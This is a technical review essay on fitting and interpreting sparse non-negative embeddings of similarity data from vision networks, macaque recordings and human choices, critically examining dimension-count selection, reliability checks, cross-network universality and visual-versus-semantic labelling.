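Two older rules use the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the matrix one of a series of orthogonal directions accounts for. In a scree test, a researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for the point where they level off. If they are 40, 22, 9, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, the researcher would keep three dimensions. The eigenvalues rarely level off this clearly, so two people may choose different numbers of dimensions.

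Parallel analysis replaces this judgement with a comparison. The researcher generates random data of the same size, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding random ones. If the first four random eigenvalues are 3.0, 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3, the researcher again keeps three dimensions in this example.

Both rules are quick because they don't require fitting an embedding. But they count orthogonal directions, whose values can be negative, and some matrices need more non-negative columns than they have non-zero eigenvalues.

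### Predicting hidden similarities

Mahner and colleagues choose the number of dimensions for SRF by cross-validation. They hide some of the similarities, fit an embedding to the rest and measure how well its dot products predict the hidden values. An embedding with too few dimensions predicts poorly because it misses real structure. If there are too many, the embedding may fit accidental details of the visible similarities, which makes its predictions for the hidden ones worse. They choose the number with the lowest prediction error.

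They divide the similarities into five parts and hide each part in turn, then repeat this with four more random divisions, for a total of 25 fits per candidate number of dimensions. They then refit the embedding to all the similarities with the chosen number of dimensions.

In simulations with a known number of dimensions, this procedure estimated that number more accurately than the scree test or parallel analysis. Mahner and colleagues varied the true number, the amount of noise and how much the dimensions overlapped. However, they generated the similarities from non-negative loadings, as SRF assumes, which probably favours their method.

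### Why ordinary cross-validation can choose too many

Hiding a similarity doesn't always make it unknown. Suppose three images have loadings of 1, 2 and 3 on a single dimension. Their similarities are:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Image 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If a researcher hides the 6, the other values still determine it, as 2 × 3 / 1. A one-column embedding that fits the visible values must therefore predict it correctly.

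An embedding with two or ten columns must also correctly predict the held-out similarity between images 2 and 3. Image 1 has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its row of loadings has length 1, and image 2's row has length 2. The dot product of these rows can be at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if they point in the same direction. The visible similarity between the two images is 2, so the second row must be twice the first. By the same argument, the third row is three times the first, so the dot product of the second and third rows is 6. The prediction error is therefore zero for any number of columns, and cross-validation cannot identify one column as the right number.

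The general version works with r "anchor" images, where r is the true number of dimensions. Let A be the table of similarities among the anchors, and let a_p and a_q list the similarities of images p and q to each anchor. Unless A happens to have no inverse, the similarity of p and q is

S_pq = a_pᵀ A⁻¹ a_q

In the example, image 1 is the only anchor, and the formula gives 2 × 1⁻¹ × 3 = 6. A researcher who knows how similar every image is to the anchors can calculate all the other similarities. For n images, this requires

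nr − r(r + 1)/2

similarities between different images, along with the anchors' similarities to themselves. With 1,854 images and 40 dimensions, that is 73,340 out of about 1.72 million pairs, or 4.3%. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation leaves 80% of the pairs visible. Mahner and colleagues prove that the known pairs don't need to follow the anchor pattern, and that other large enough selections also generally determine the hidden values, at least locally.

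Without noise, the error falls as dimensions are added, reaches zero at the true number, and stays there. Any small disturbance, such as a fit that stops slightly early, can put the lowest error at the true number or any larger one. Smaller numbers have clearly higher errors, so a mistake will nearly always be an overestimate.

### The restricted hold-out

Mahner and colleagues try to prevent this by removing some similarities before cross-validation begins:

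1. They delete random pairs from the matrix and count how many of its leading eigenvector directions remain stable.
2. They find the smallest share of pairs, p*, that preserves at least 90% of the strength of those directions.
3. They keep a random selection of pairs and hide the rest throughout. With five-fold cross-validation, they keep 1.25 p* of the pairs, up to a maximum of 95%, so that each fit uses p*.

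None of these steps depends on the number of columns being tested. For CLIP, p* was 0.71, so they kept 89% of the pairs. Each fit used 71% of all pairs to predict another 18%.

According to Mahner and colleagues, this keeps the number of visible similarities too low to determine the hidden ones. I doubt this is true for CLIP. The visible 71% comes to about 1.22 million pairs, nearly 17 times the 73,340 that would be enough for an exact 40-dimensional embedding. Theorems about randomly chosen pairs require more than this minimum, by a factor that depends on the number of images. But the calibration only lowers the visible share from 80% to 71%, without checking whether the visible pairs stay below the number the theorems require.

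The simulations don't settle this question, because they compare the restricted procedure with the scree test and parallel analysis but not with ordinary cross-validation. The procedure may work well for another reason. If each similarity contains its own random error, the errors in the hidden similarities can't be predicted from those in the visible ones, so an embedding with too many columns will predict the hidden similarities less accurately.

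A network's similarities have no such measurement error, because a researcher calculates them all from the same activations. With the RBF kernel, the similarity matrix of 1,854 photographs with different activations has 1,854 non-zero eigenvalues, so fewer columns cannot reproduce it exactly. There is no true number of dimensions like the one in the simulations, and other methods suggest that networks use far more than a few dozen. Cross-validation finds how many columns help to predict the hidden similarities for a particular set of images and kernel.

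### Using the same number for every network

In the 162-network study, Mahner and colleagues fitted embeddings with 10, 30, 50, 100 and 200 columns, and used 50 columns for all comparisons between networks. Using the same number lets them pair each column of one network with exactly one column of another. If one network had 40 columns and another had 70, at least 30 would be unpaired, and the networks might seem to differ only because of the rule used to choose the number of columns.

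The disadvantage is that 50 dimensions may suit some networks better than others. A network trained to remove noise from images may need fewer dimensions than one trained to match images with text. SRF's cross-validation gave 40 for CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the 162 networks, though with one photograph per object instead of twelve.

Mahner and colleagues report that their main results don't depend on the choice of 50 dimensions. This supports conclusions about networks in general, such as whether widely shared dimensions tend to be semantic. It gives less support to conclusions about a single column, because an average over thousands of columns can stay the same while individual columns merge or split.

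### Why studies find different numbers

Human judgements of the 1,854 THINGS objects have produced embeddings with anywhere from 35 to 68 columns:

| Data | Method | Number of columns |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 million human choices | SPoSE, original embedding | 49 |
| About 1.5 million human choices | SPoSE, average of 20 later runs | 52 |
| About 1.5 million human choices | VICE, average of 20 runs | 44 |
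| 4.7 million human choices | SPoSE | 66 |
| 4.7 million human choices | VICE | 68 |
| 4.7 million human choices, converted to similarities | SRF | 35 |
| 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16 | VICE | 70 |
| Similarities from CLIP ViT-L/14 | SRF | 40 |
| Similarities from recordings in macaque visual cortex | SRF | 78 |

Tripling the number of human choices added 14 to 17 columns with SPoSE and 24 with VICE, presumably because the extra data made it possible to detect weaker or rarer dimensions, not because people's mental representations became more complex. The random starting point matters much less. Across the 20 VICE runs, the number of columns had a standard deviation of only 1.6.

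The similar numbers of dimensions in the two embeddings, 70 for VGG-16 and 68 for humans, are therefore not good evidence that the network and people use about the same number. The network's embedding describes 13 times as many images and comes from four times as many choices, which are simulated and so have no human inconsistency. With 200 million simulated choices, VICE might well keep more than 70 dimensions.

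SRF may have kept as few as 35 columns for the human data partly because of noise. Each pair of objects appears in only about eight of the 4.7 million triplets on average, which gives a rough estimate of how often people kept the pair together and can hide fine distinctions. SRF kept 78 columns for the macaque recordings, which used the same number of images, but that doesn't mean a macaque's visual cortex represents more properties than a person does.

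The 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding has 31 more columns than SRF's, but they hardly improve its predictions. Its accuracy on new choices was only 0.15 percentage points higher, a difference of three choices in 2,000. Both embeddings correlated at 0.90 with separate human similarity ratings of 48 objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a proportionally larger reduction for 36 foods, where VICE needed five columns on average and SPoSE needed 16. The accuracies of typical embeddings were 69.3% and 69.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

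Accuracy is a poor test of whether the additional columns are useful, because a rare dimension affects few predictions. Suppose only 20 of the 1,854 objects load on a column. The column changes a prediction only if at least two of those objects appear in the same triplet, which happens in about one random triplet in 3,000. Even if the column corrected the prediction every time, accuracy would rise by only 0.03 percentage points. Thirty-one such columns could add at most about one point, so a gain of 0.15 points is compatible with some of them being real.

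This may also explain part of the difference between the methods. VICE keeps a column if six objects clearly load on it, even if it contributes little to the predictions overall. SRF's cross-validation minimises the average error over all hidden pairs, and a column that matters for only a few pairs barely changes that average.

### What goes wrong with too few or too many

With too few columns, distinct properties disappear or merge, as dogs and birds did in the first example. A merged column can be hard to recognise. If its top images show white birds and white dogs, a rater may call it "animal", "white" or both, whereas two separate columns would have made the answer clear.

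With too many columns, one property can be split across several. A food column might become one for sweet food and one for savoury food, which could be a useful distinction, or two columns that nobody can tell apart.

The additional columns can also fit noise or peculiarities of the sample. Mahner and colleagues warn that such columns may still seem meaningful. People can easily find something in common among a handful of photographs, so a plausible name for a column is weak evidence that it belongs in the embedding.

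### Is SRF tolerant of a wrong number?

Mahner and colleagues argue that modest mistakes in the number of columns have modest costs. They support this with a formula for the error in the loadings when an embedding has r columns instead of the true number r*:

relative error ≥ (1 − (r/r*)^(1/4))²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two embeddings' loadings, divided by the sum of the squared true loadings. Before this calculation, the columns of the two embeddings are matched as well as possible and any missing columns are filled with zeros. The error is 3.6% for an embedding with twice the true number of columns, 2.5% for one with half the true number, and 0.3% for one with 50 columns instead of 40.

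These percentages are lower bounds, so an error of at least 3.6% could be 4% or 60%. The formula uses only the sum of the squared loadings in each of the two tables, so it doesn't measure whether their columns describe the same properties. It gives the smallest possible distance between the tables, which occurs when they differ only in scale.

A more basic problem is that the derivation's assumptions conflict. It assumes that both embeddings reproduce the same similarities on average, including each image's similarity to itself. That self-similarity is the sum of the image's squared loadings, so the total over all images must be the same for both embeddings. Yet the derivation concludes that the total is √2 times as large in an embedding with twice as many columns. If the totals are equal, the argument from size only gives a lower bound of zero on the error.

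If the true number of dimensions in the dogs and birds example is two and a researcher fits three columns, SRF may return the three-column version in the first table. That version reproduces every similarity exactly, but its relative error is 45%, far above the formula's lower bound of 1.1%. SRF could also leave the third column empty, which would give an error of zero. Both solutions fit equally well, and SRF has no penalty favouring the simpler one.

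The recovery simulations don't test how SRF performs with the wrong number of dimensions, because it was given the true number in all of them. SRF may tolerate a wrong number in practice, especially when the columns overlap little. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular column can refit the embedding with, say, 30, 40 and 60 columns and check whether that column appears in each version.

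## Checking whether the same dimensions come back

When an embedding is refitted, the order of its columns is arbitrary, so "food" might be column 3 in one version and column 41 in the other. Researchers therefore need to match the columns of the two versions to check whether a dimension has reappeared. Refitting from a new random starting point tests only the fitting procedure, while changing the photographs or the network tests whether the dimension is more general.

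### Matching columns

Suppose two runs on the same data produce three columns each. We have named the columns of the first run, and these are their correlations with the columns of the second:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| "dog" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "food" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The simplest rule pairs each column with its best match. This pairs both "animal" and "dog" with P and leaves Q unpaired. The average correlation is 0.83, which doesn't show that two columns share one counterpart.

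One-to-one matching gives every column a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total. Here it pairs "animal" with Q, "dog" with P and "food" with R, for a total of 2.2 and an average of 0.73. Pairing "animal" with P would leave Q for "dog" and lower the total to 2.0. With 50 columns there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

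Both rules look for high correlations, and some correlations are high by luck. Split-half reliability removes this advantage:

1. Divide the images into two halves.
2. Match the columns of two runs using only the first half.
3. Correlate the matched columns on the second half.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of runs, and preferably for other ways of dividing the images, and average the results.

If two runs had 20 unrelated columns each, a column's best match in the other run would have a correlation of roughly 0.24 over 60 images, purely by chance. The same pair would average about zero on another 60 images. With 68 columns and 927 objects (half of those in THINGS), the chance correlation is only about 0.08, so matching columns on one set of images and measuring their correlation on another matters mainly for small image sets.

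Both runs used all the images for fitting, so the second half is not new data, and high reliability doesn't show that a dimension would reappear with other photographs.

### Agreement between runs

In the VGG-16 study, Mahner and colleagues fitted the embedding 32 times from different starting points. They matched columns on the odd-numbered objects and correlated them on the even-numbered ones. Before averaging the correlations, they applied the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, so correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 average to 0.77 instead of 0.70. They used the run with the highest average for all later analyses.

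This test is lenient because it uses best matches. If Mahner and colleagues took the single best match among all 31 other runs, as their wording suggests, a column could score highly by recurring in only one of them. An average can also hide weak columns. With sixty columns at 0.95 and ten at 0.30, the ordinary average is still 0.86. Anyone relying on a particular column should therefore check that column's reliability.

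Muttenthaler and colleagues compared VICE with SPoSE by running each method 20 times on human choices. They correlated each column with its best match in each of the 19 other runs, and counted the column as recurring if the average correlation was above 0.8.

| Items judged | VICE columns | Recurring | SPoSE columns | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 44 | 87.01% | 52 | 81.30% |
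| 2,372 adjectives | 21 | 76.76% | 22 | 71.64% |
| 36 foods | 5 | 87.38% | 16 | 62.88% |

The difference was statistically significant for objects and foods but not for adjectives. However, a higher percentage doesn't mean more recurring dimensions. The percentages correspond to about 38 VICE columns and 42 SPoSE columns for objects, and about four and ten for foods. VICE keeps fewer columns and may leave out some that SPoSE finds repeatedly. The SPoSE counts may also include several columns with the same best match.

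For SRF, Mahner and colleagues used 30 runs and 100 random divisions of the images. The average reliability was above 0.82 for every dataset, including the CLIP activations. These values include the Spearman–Brown correction, which changes a correlation r to 2r/(1 + r), so a corrected 0.82 corresponds to an uncorrected 0.69.

Psychologists use this correction when they split a test's questions in half, because a score based on half the questions is noisier than one based on all of them. Here, the halves contain the images used to calculate the correlation. Using twice as many images would make the correlation more precise but not higher on average, so the uncorrected value is probably fairer to compare with the other studies.

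### Why researchers report one run

Matching the columns of 30 similar embeddings and averaging their loadings may not give a good embedding, even if each of the 30 is good. In the earlier example with a dog and a cat, one solution had the columns "animal" and "dog", and the other had "animals other than dogs" and "animals, especially dogs". Matching and averaging these columns lowers the similarity of the dog and the cat from 1 to 0.81. It also gives the dog a loading of 0.5 on the first column, where one solution has 1 and the other has 0.

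Mahner and colleagues therefore report the most central SRF run, whose columns agree best with the other runs' columns. Its loadings were estimated together, and their dot products are the fitted similarities. But a single run can contain a column that few other runs have, so it helps to publish each column's agreement across runs alongside the embedding.

### Stable columns can still be wrong

High agreement shows that the same data, method and settings repeatedly produce the same columns. If every plant in the image set is green, for example, every run may return the same merged column for "green" and "plant". Agreement also depends on the researcher's settings, such as the kernel bandwidth or the starting directions of a sparse autoencoder.

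Low agreement doesn't show that a property is missing from the network either, because the similarities may simply leave the axes undetermined.

### Other photographs

Testing whether a dimension reappears with new photographs is harder, because each column of an embedding lists one dimension's loadings for particular images. Embeddings of two different image sets have no rows in common, so their columns cannot be correlated.

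In the 162-network study, Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in cluttered real-world scenes and from varied viewpoints. For each image set, they ranked the networks by how widely each one's dimensions recurred in the others. The two rankings correlated at 0.81.

This shows that a network with widely shared dimensions on THINGS usually has them on ObjectNet too. But the ranking of networks could stay the same even if every dimension changed. For example, a network might share "food" and "animal" with the others on THINGS, and "kitchen" and "seen from above" on ObjectNet. A more direct test would be to learn a rule that predicts each THINGS loading from the network's activations, apply it to the ObjectNet photographs, and compare the predictions with the loadings fitted to ObjectNet.

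### Comparing 162 networks

Different networks can process the same photographs, so their columns can be compared directly. The 162 networks were 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolutions nor the attention mechanism of transformers) and three hybrids. Some had learned to classify labelled images, some to match images with text, and some had learned from images alone. Each network had 50 columns, one per dimension, which made 8,100 dimensions in total.

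Mahner and colleagues gave each dimension a universality score. They paired the columns of every two networks one to one and measured the agreement of each pair w and v by the squared cosine,

cos²(w, v) = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²)

Two non-negative columns nearly always have a cosine above zero, even if they are unrelated. If each column has a loading of 1 on a random half of the images and 0 on the rest, their cosine is about 0.5. With a random 5% of the images instead of half, it is about 0.05. Without a correction, dense columns would therefore seem more universal than sparse ones.

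To estimate the agreement expected by chance, Mahner and colleagues shuffled the images in one of the two embeddings 1,000 times and matched the columns again each time. They took the value a that only 5% of these chance matches exceeded, and calculated

adjusted agreement = (cos² − a) / (1 − a)

with negative results set to zero. If a cosine is 0.8 and a is 0.10, the adjusted agreement is (0.64 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.60. The universality of a dimension is its average adjusted agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks. A score of 0.30 can therefore mean moderate agreement with all of them, or an agreement of 0.60 with half and none with the rest.

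One-to-one matching also lowers the score when two networks divide a property differently. Suppose one network has a single column for food and another has two columns of equal strength, for sweet and savoury food. The cosine between the "food" column and either of the other two is 0.71, so the squared cosine is 0.5, although both embeddings contain the same information about food. Mahner and colleagues considered a measure that allows combinations of columns, but chose one-to-one matching because they wanted to know whether the same individual dimension recurs. Using best matches instead of one-to-one matching made little difference, with the two versions of the score correlating at 0.978.

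### How widely the dimensions recur

The scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. For comparison, Mahner and colleagues fitted the embedding to each network five times and calculated the same score between runs. The median was 0.84, which serves as a ceiling because a dimension can hardly match other networks better than it matches another fit to the same network. The most universal dimension reached 64% of this ceiling. If they had also retrained each network from scratch, the ceiling would probably have been lower, and the agreement between networks would have seemed closer to it.

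The average score was only about 0.2, so most dimensions are far from universal. About 80% of networks had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and one in the bottom quarter. Practically every network would have both if the scores were scattered at random, because each has 50 dimensions, though Mahner and colleagues present the result as evidence that most networks contain both kinds. The other 20% show that some networks are more typical than others across all their dimensions.

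A low score can also reflect a poor fit. Agreement between runs of the same network was as low as 0.23 for some dimensions, and a dimension that varies that much within one network can't recur reliably in others. Comparing each score with that dimension's own ceiling, instead of the median ceiling, would help to separate unusual properties from unstable dimensions.

The ranking of networks hardly depended on which networks were compared. With random subsets of only 32 networks, the ranking had a median correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking. When Mahner and colleagues scored each network only against networks with other types of architecture, the correlation was 0.83.

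They also ran several controls through the same procedure:

| Representation | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

The first four rows show that the dimensions shared by trained networks come from training and aren't already present in the pixels. The last row shows that untrained networks, which pass the same photographs through random filters, share dimensions about as much as trained networks do, but the dimensions are different. Agreement between networks is therefore not enough to show that they have learned something important about the world.

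### What the shared dimensions are about

Mahner and colleagues grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and had people label one representative dimension from each cluster as "semantic", "visual", "both" or "neither". They recruited 570 participants online and kept the 432 who passed an attention check.

The share of dimensions rated "neither", meaning that people saw no clear pattern in the images, fell from 78% among the least universal dimensions to 4% among the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were rated "semantic" or "both", which leaves about 16% for "visual". The share of visual dimensions was roughly the same at every level of universality, so the main change is from dimensions with no clear pattern to dimensions about kinds of objects.

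These percentages count clusters, so a dimension that recurs in a hundred networks may count only once, while a hundred dimensions that don't recur may count a hundred times. The percentages therefore don't describe the average column of a network. The labels are also uncertain. When each dimension's raters were split into two groups, the groups chose the same majority label in a median of 57% of splits. Agreement was highest for "neither" (77%) and lowest for "both" (35%).

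Two analyses that did not use raters support the result. Each object has twelve photographs, so the variation in a column's loadings can be divided into differences between objects and differences between photographs of the same object. A column that is high for every photograph of a lime and low for every photograph of a brick varies mainly between objects. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between objects, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same object.

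Mahner and colleagues also tried to predict the loadings from a language model's representations of the objects' names, and from image statistics such as brightness, edges and colour. The better the names predicted a dimension, the more universal it tended to be (a correlation of 0.62). For the image statistics, the correlation was 0.00.

Using the penultimate layer favours this outcome, though earlier layers gave a similar but weaker result. At 10% of a network's depth, people labelled only 3% of dimensions as semantic, but the more universal dimensions were still easier to interpret.

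Universal dimensions explain about as much of the similarity between images in a network as dimensions peculiar to that network, most of which people can't interpret. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much less of the similarity matrix the embedding explained. The correlation between this loss and the dimension's universality was 0.01. A description limited to the shared dimensions would therefore be readable but leave out much of what makes images similar in that network.

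### Architecture, training and size

Mahner and colleagues compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The p-values in the table include a correction for multiple tests.

| Difference | Number of networks | Estimated effect on universality | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of architecture | 64 | 7% of variance | 0.33 |
| Visual task | 23 | 60% of variance | < 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other training without labels | 10 | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
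| Training with images, text or both | 9 | 38% of variance | 0.43 |
| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | 0.18 standard deviations | > 0.99 |

They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The evidence is fairly good for architecture and for the size of ImageNet, where the estimated effects are small. It is weaker for the training objective. The contrastive networks, which mostly learn to recognise altered versions of the same image, had clearly higher scores than the others, and a group of ten is too small to justify dismissing the difference. The comparison of images and text, with nine networks, is also too small to rule out a large effect.

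The visual task did affect how universal the dimensions were. The 23 networks in that comparison had the same architecture and training images, but each had learned a different task. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least. All of them scored low compared with the full set, with group averages from 0.05 to 0.12. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrowness of the tasks.

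Training images may affect the score when they differ enough. Seven CLIP networks trained on different collections from the web had similar scores. But among four other networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.086 for scenes and just over 0.10 for two varied collections of objects. The face collection was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so the low score was not due to too few images. The test also used photographs of objects, which puts a network trained only on faces at a disadvantage.

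Universality did not correlate reliably with a network's number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04), so choosing a larger or more accurate network is not a safer way to find widely shared dimensions.

### Macaque recordings and human choices

Networks with more universal dimensions were better at predicting brain activity and behaviour. Mahner and colleagues used recordings from two macaques that had seen the same 22,248 photographs, taken in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They predicted the activity at each recording site from a network's 50 loadings and tested the predictions on held-out images. Across networks, prediction accuracy correlated with universality at 0.74. For predictions of 4.6 million human odd-one-out choices, the correlation was 0.76.

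Networks differ in many ways that could produce such correlations, so a comparison within each network is more convincing. Mahner and colleagues predicted 42% of human choices on average using only the more universal half of a network's dimensions, compared with 37% using the other half and 33% by guessing. All 50 dimensions together predicted about 44%, only slightly more than the universal half and far below the 64% that embeddings fitted to human choices achieve. The universal half also predicted the macaque recordings better than the other half.

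The shared dimensions might predict these data only because they group photographs by object. After Mahner and colleagues adjusted for how consistently each network does this, the correlation for macaques barely changed, at 0.76, and the correlation for human choices fell to 0.58.

Among untrained networks, universality also correlated with accuracy on human choices (0.67), although these networks were only 35% accurate. It had no such relation with the macaque recordings (0.06). Part of the link with human choices may therefore come from the photographs and the architectures rather than from learning.

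Mahner and colleagues suggest that networks and brains share dimensions because the same visual world shaped both. They acknowledge that their networks are biased towards tasks that humans find useful. The shared dimensions could also arise because people chose the tasks, training images and test photographs, and so favoured the distinctions that people make. Testing networks trained for purposes with little human relevance would help separate these explanations.

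### Training on human similarity judgements

If shared dimensions resemble human ones, making a network more human-like should make its dimensions more universal. Mahner and colleagues tested this with nine networks further trained to imitate a "teacher" network that other researchers had aligned with human similarity judgements. Universality rose in eight of the nine, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. Accuracy on human choices increased from 48% to 58%, and predictions of the macaque recordings also improved.

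This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated networks, because each network is compared with itself before and after the further training. But in that training the networks also learned from a new teacher, which alone might have made them more typical. Training copies of the same networks with a version of the teacher that had not been aligned with human judgements would show how much of the increase is due to those judgements.

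### Do networks converge?

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) had already found that diverse networks share structure, which matches responses in human visual cortex better than structure specific to one network does. The 162-network study, which Bonner also co-authored, extends this finding to macaque recordings and human choices, and describes what the shared dimensions contain.

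Gröger, Wen and Brbić are more sceptical. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they argue that networks mainly agree on which images are close neighbours.

These results are compatible because the narrow kernel in the 162-network study also emphasises close neighbours. Photographs of the same object have similar loadings on the dimensions that recur most widely, and are often neighbours. The study provides much less evidence about broad relationships, such as whether tools are closer to vehicles than to food. Repeating it with a wider kernel could test these relationships, although the columns would also vary more from run to run.

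The two sides may also mean different things by convergence. An average universality of 0.2 against a ceiling of 0.84 is far from a common representation, and Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as far from complete. But it is enough for some dimensions to recur across very different networks.

Size and universality were almost unrelated across the 162 networks, which doesn't support the claim that networks become more alike as they grow. But these networks also differ in many other ways, which could make an effect of size hard to detect. A better test would compare small and large versions of the same network, trained on the same images.

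## Naming the dimensions and sorting visual from semantic

A dimension that appears in every run still needs a name, and someone has to judge whether the property it represents is visual or semantic. The VGG-16 study's main finding, that the network's dimensions are more visual than people's, depends on these judgments.

### Collecting names

Mahner and colleagues asked twelve participants in their laboratory to name each of VGG-16's 70 dimensions. For each dimension, a participant saw 30 photographs in five rows of six and could write up to five labels. The top row contained the photographs with the highest loadings, and the other rows contained photographs from further down the ranking, at the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles.

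The lower rows make it easier to choose between names. If the top row shows limes, lettuces and cucumbers, "green" and "plant" fit equally well. Green bottles in the next row would favour "green", and carrots would favour "plant". The bottom row may be less useful. If the percentiles cover all 24,102 photographs, that row shows those ranked around 7,700th. In an embedding as sparse as the first SPoSE one, many photographs ranked that low would barely have the property.

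Mahner and colleagues made a word cloud of the six most frequent labels for each dimension, with more frequent labels shown larger. The clouds are a poor measure of agreement because a word's size depends only on how often participants used that word, even if other labels mean nearly the same thing. Suppose five participants write "food", four "meal" and three "edible" for one dimension, while for another five write "green", four "garden" and three "fresh". The two clouds would have the same pattern of sizes, although the participants agree about the first dimension and may disagree about the second.

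The participants named only the network's dimensions. For the human embedding, Mahner and colleagues matched each of the 68 dimensions with the most similar one from the 2020 study by Hebart and colleagues and reused the name people had given it, using each name only once. The 2020 study had 49 dimensions, which would leave at least 19 without a name. Mahner and colleagues may have used a later version with 66 dimensions, since they describe the source as fitted to the same human choices as the human embedding.

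### Sorting by two experts

Mahner and colleagues needed categories instead of free labels to compare people with the network. Two experts from the laboratory classified each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture of both or unclear. They also judged whether it reflected a single concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret. They agreed on 81.86% of dimensions for the first judgment and 90.00% for the second, and a third rater settled the disagreements.

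Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If both experts called 50% of dimensions semantic, 20% visual, 20% mixed and 10% unclear, assigning labels at random in those proportions would produce 34% agreement (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The observed 81.86% would be 73% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. If they also judged that 80% of dimensions reflect a single concept, 12% several and 8% none, chance agreement on interpretability would be 66%, and the observed 90% would give a kappa of 0.71. With these hypothetical proportions, the experts would be about equally reliable on both questions.

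The experts did not know whether a dimension came from people or from a network, but they may have been able to guess. The human embedding covers one photograph per object, so a grid with three photographs of limes could only come from a network, unless Mahner and colleagues limited the grids to the photographs that people had judged. The experts had probably also seen the published human dimensions. An expert who guessed that a dimension came from a network, and expected networks to rely on appearance, could easily have labeled a doubtful case as visual.

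### How VGG-16 differs from people

Semantic dimensions clearly dominated the human embedding, which had only a few mixed ones. In VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions were much more prominent.

How visual the network seems depends on how we count the mixed dimensions. If an embedding had 30% semantic, 30% mixed, 30% visual and 10% unclear dimensions, 60% would be at least partly visual and 60% would also be at least partly semantic. Comparing VGG-16 with people is therefore more informative than calling it "mostly visual".

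The experts called five of the 68 human dimensions (7.35%) and six of the 70 VGG-16 dimensions (8.57%) unclear. In their supplement, Mahner and colleagues report that dimensions the experts could not interpret carried 3.83% of the total weight in the human embedding and 8.02% in VGG-16's. If these are roughly the same dimensions as the unclear ones, an unclear dimension has about half the average weight in the human embedding and about the average weight in VGG-16's.

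Mahner and colleagues also measured which dimensions matter most for odd-one-out choices. For each of 10 million random triplets, they removed one dimension at a time and treated the one whose removal changed the predicted probabilities most as the most relevant. In people, semantic dimensions were even more dominant by this measure than in the embedding as a whole. In VGG-16, visual and mixed dimensions were more relevant.

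The photographs may contribute to the difference. VGG-16's embedding uses twelve additional photographs of each object, which vary the background, lighting and viewpoint but add no new kinds of objects. Refitting the embedding on only the 1,854 photographs that people judged would show how much this matters.

### Other networks and earlier layers

The experts also sorted the dimensions of four other networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. The first two learned to classify images, as VGG-16 did, but have different architectures. Barlow Twins learned without labels, by producing similar activations for altered versions of the same image. All four networks had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, although the difference was smaller for CLIP.

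Training on category labels can't be the only cause, because Barlow Twins had no labels and CLIP learned from descriptions that often contain much more than a category name. CLIP's weaker lean may be due to language, but CLIP also learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images than the ImageNet classifiers did. Mahner and colleagues mention both as possible ways to make networks more like people. To separate them, a researcher could compare networks trained on the same images with and without text.

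VGG-16's bias toward visual dimensions was stronger in its convolutional layers than in its penultimate layer. The global average pooling applied to the convolutional layers could explain part of this difference, because it discards spatial layout, which may make some objects harder to recognise from the activations.

Networks other than VGG-16 show the same trend. In the 162-network study, online raters also labelled 2,098 dimensions from earlier layers. The share of purely semantic dimensions rose from 3% near the input to 19% at the penultimate layer. Raters called another 14% of the dimensions near the input both semantic and visual.

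### Checking the labels with text

Two experts who share a bias can agree and still be wrong, so Mahner and colleagues checked the labels with a word embedding, which represents words by numbers derived from how people use them in text. "Lime" and "lemon" get similar numbers because they occur in similar sentences. These numbers should predict loadings on "food" better than loadings on "round", a property doughnuts share with wheels and coins.

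The method distinguished visual from semantic dimensions with a balanced accuracy of up to 90% for the human embedding. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for visual and semantic dimensions. If 50 of 60 dimensions were semantic, someone who always answered "semantic" would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that the experts' labels reflect a difference that also appears in text. But Mahner and colleagues left out the mixed and unclear dimensions, which are the hardest to sort.

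It is less clear whether the check supports the claim that networks are more visual than people. In the main text, Mahner and colleagues report a similar pattern of visual bias and conclude that the result doesn't come only from the raters. This seems to contradict the supplement, where they report a "very similar semantic bias" in people and networks. The accuracy doesn't resolve this, because it measures the method's agreement with the experts' labels, not how many visual dimensions each embedding has. Leaving out the mixed dimensions also removes part of the difference between VGG-16 and people.

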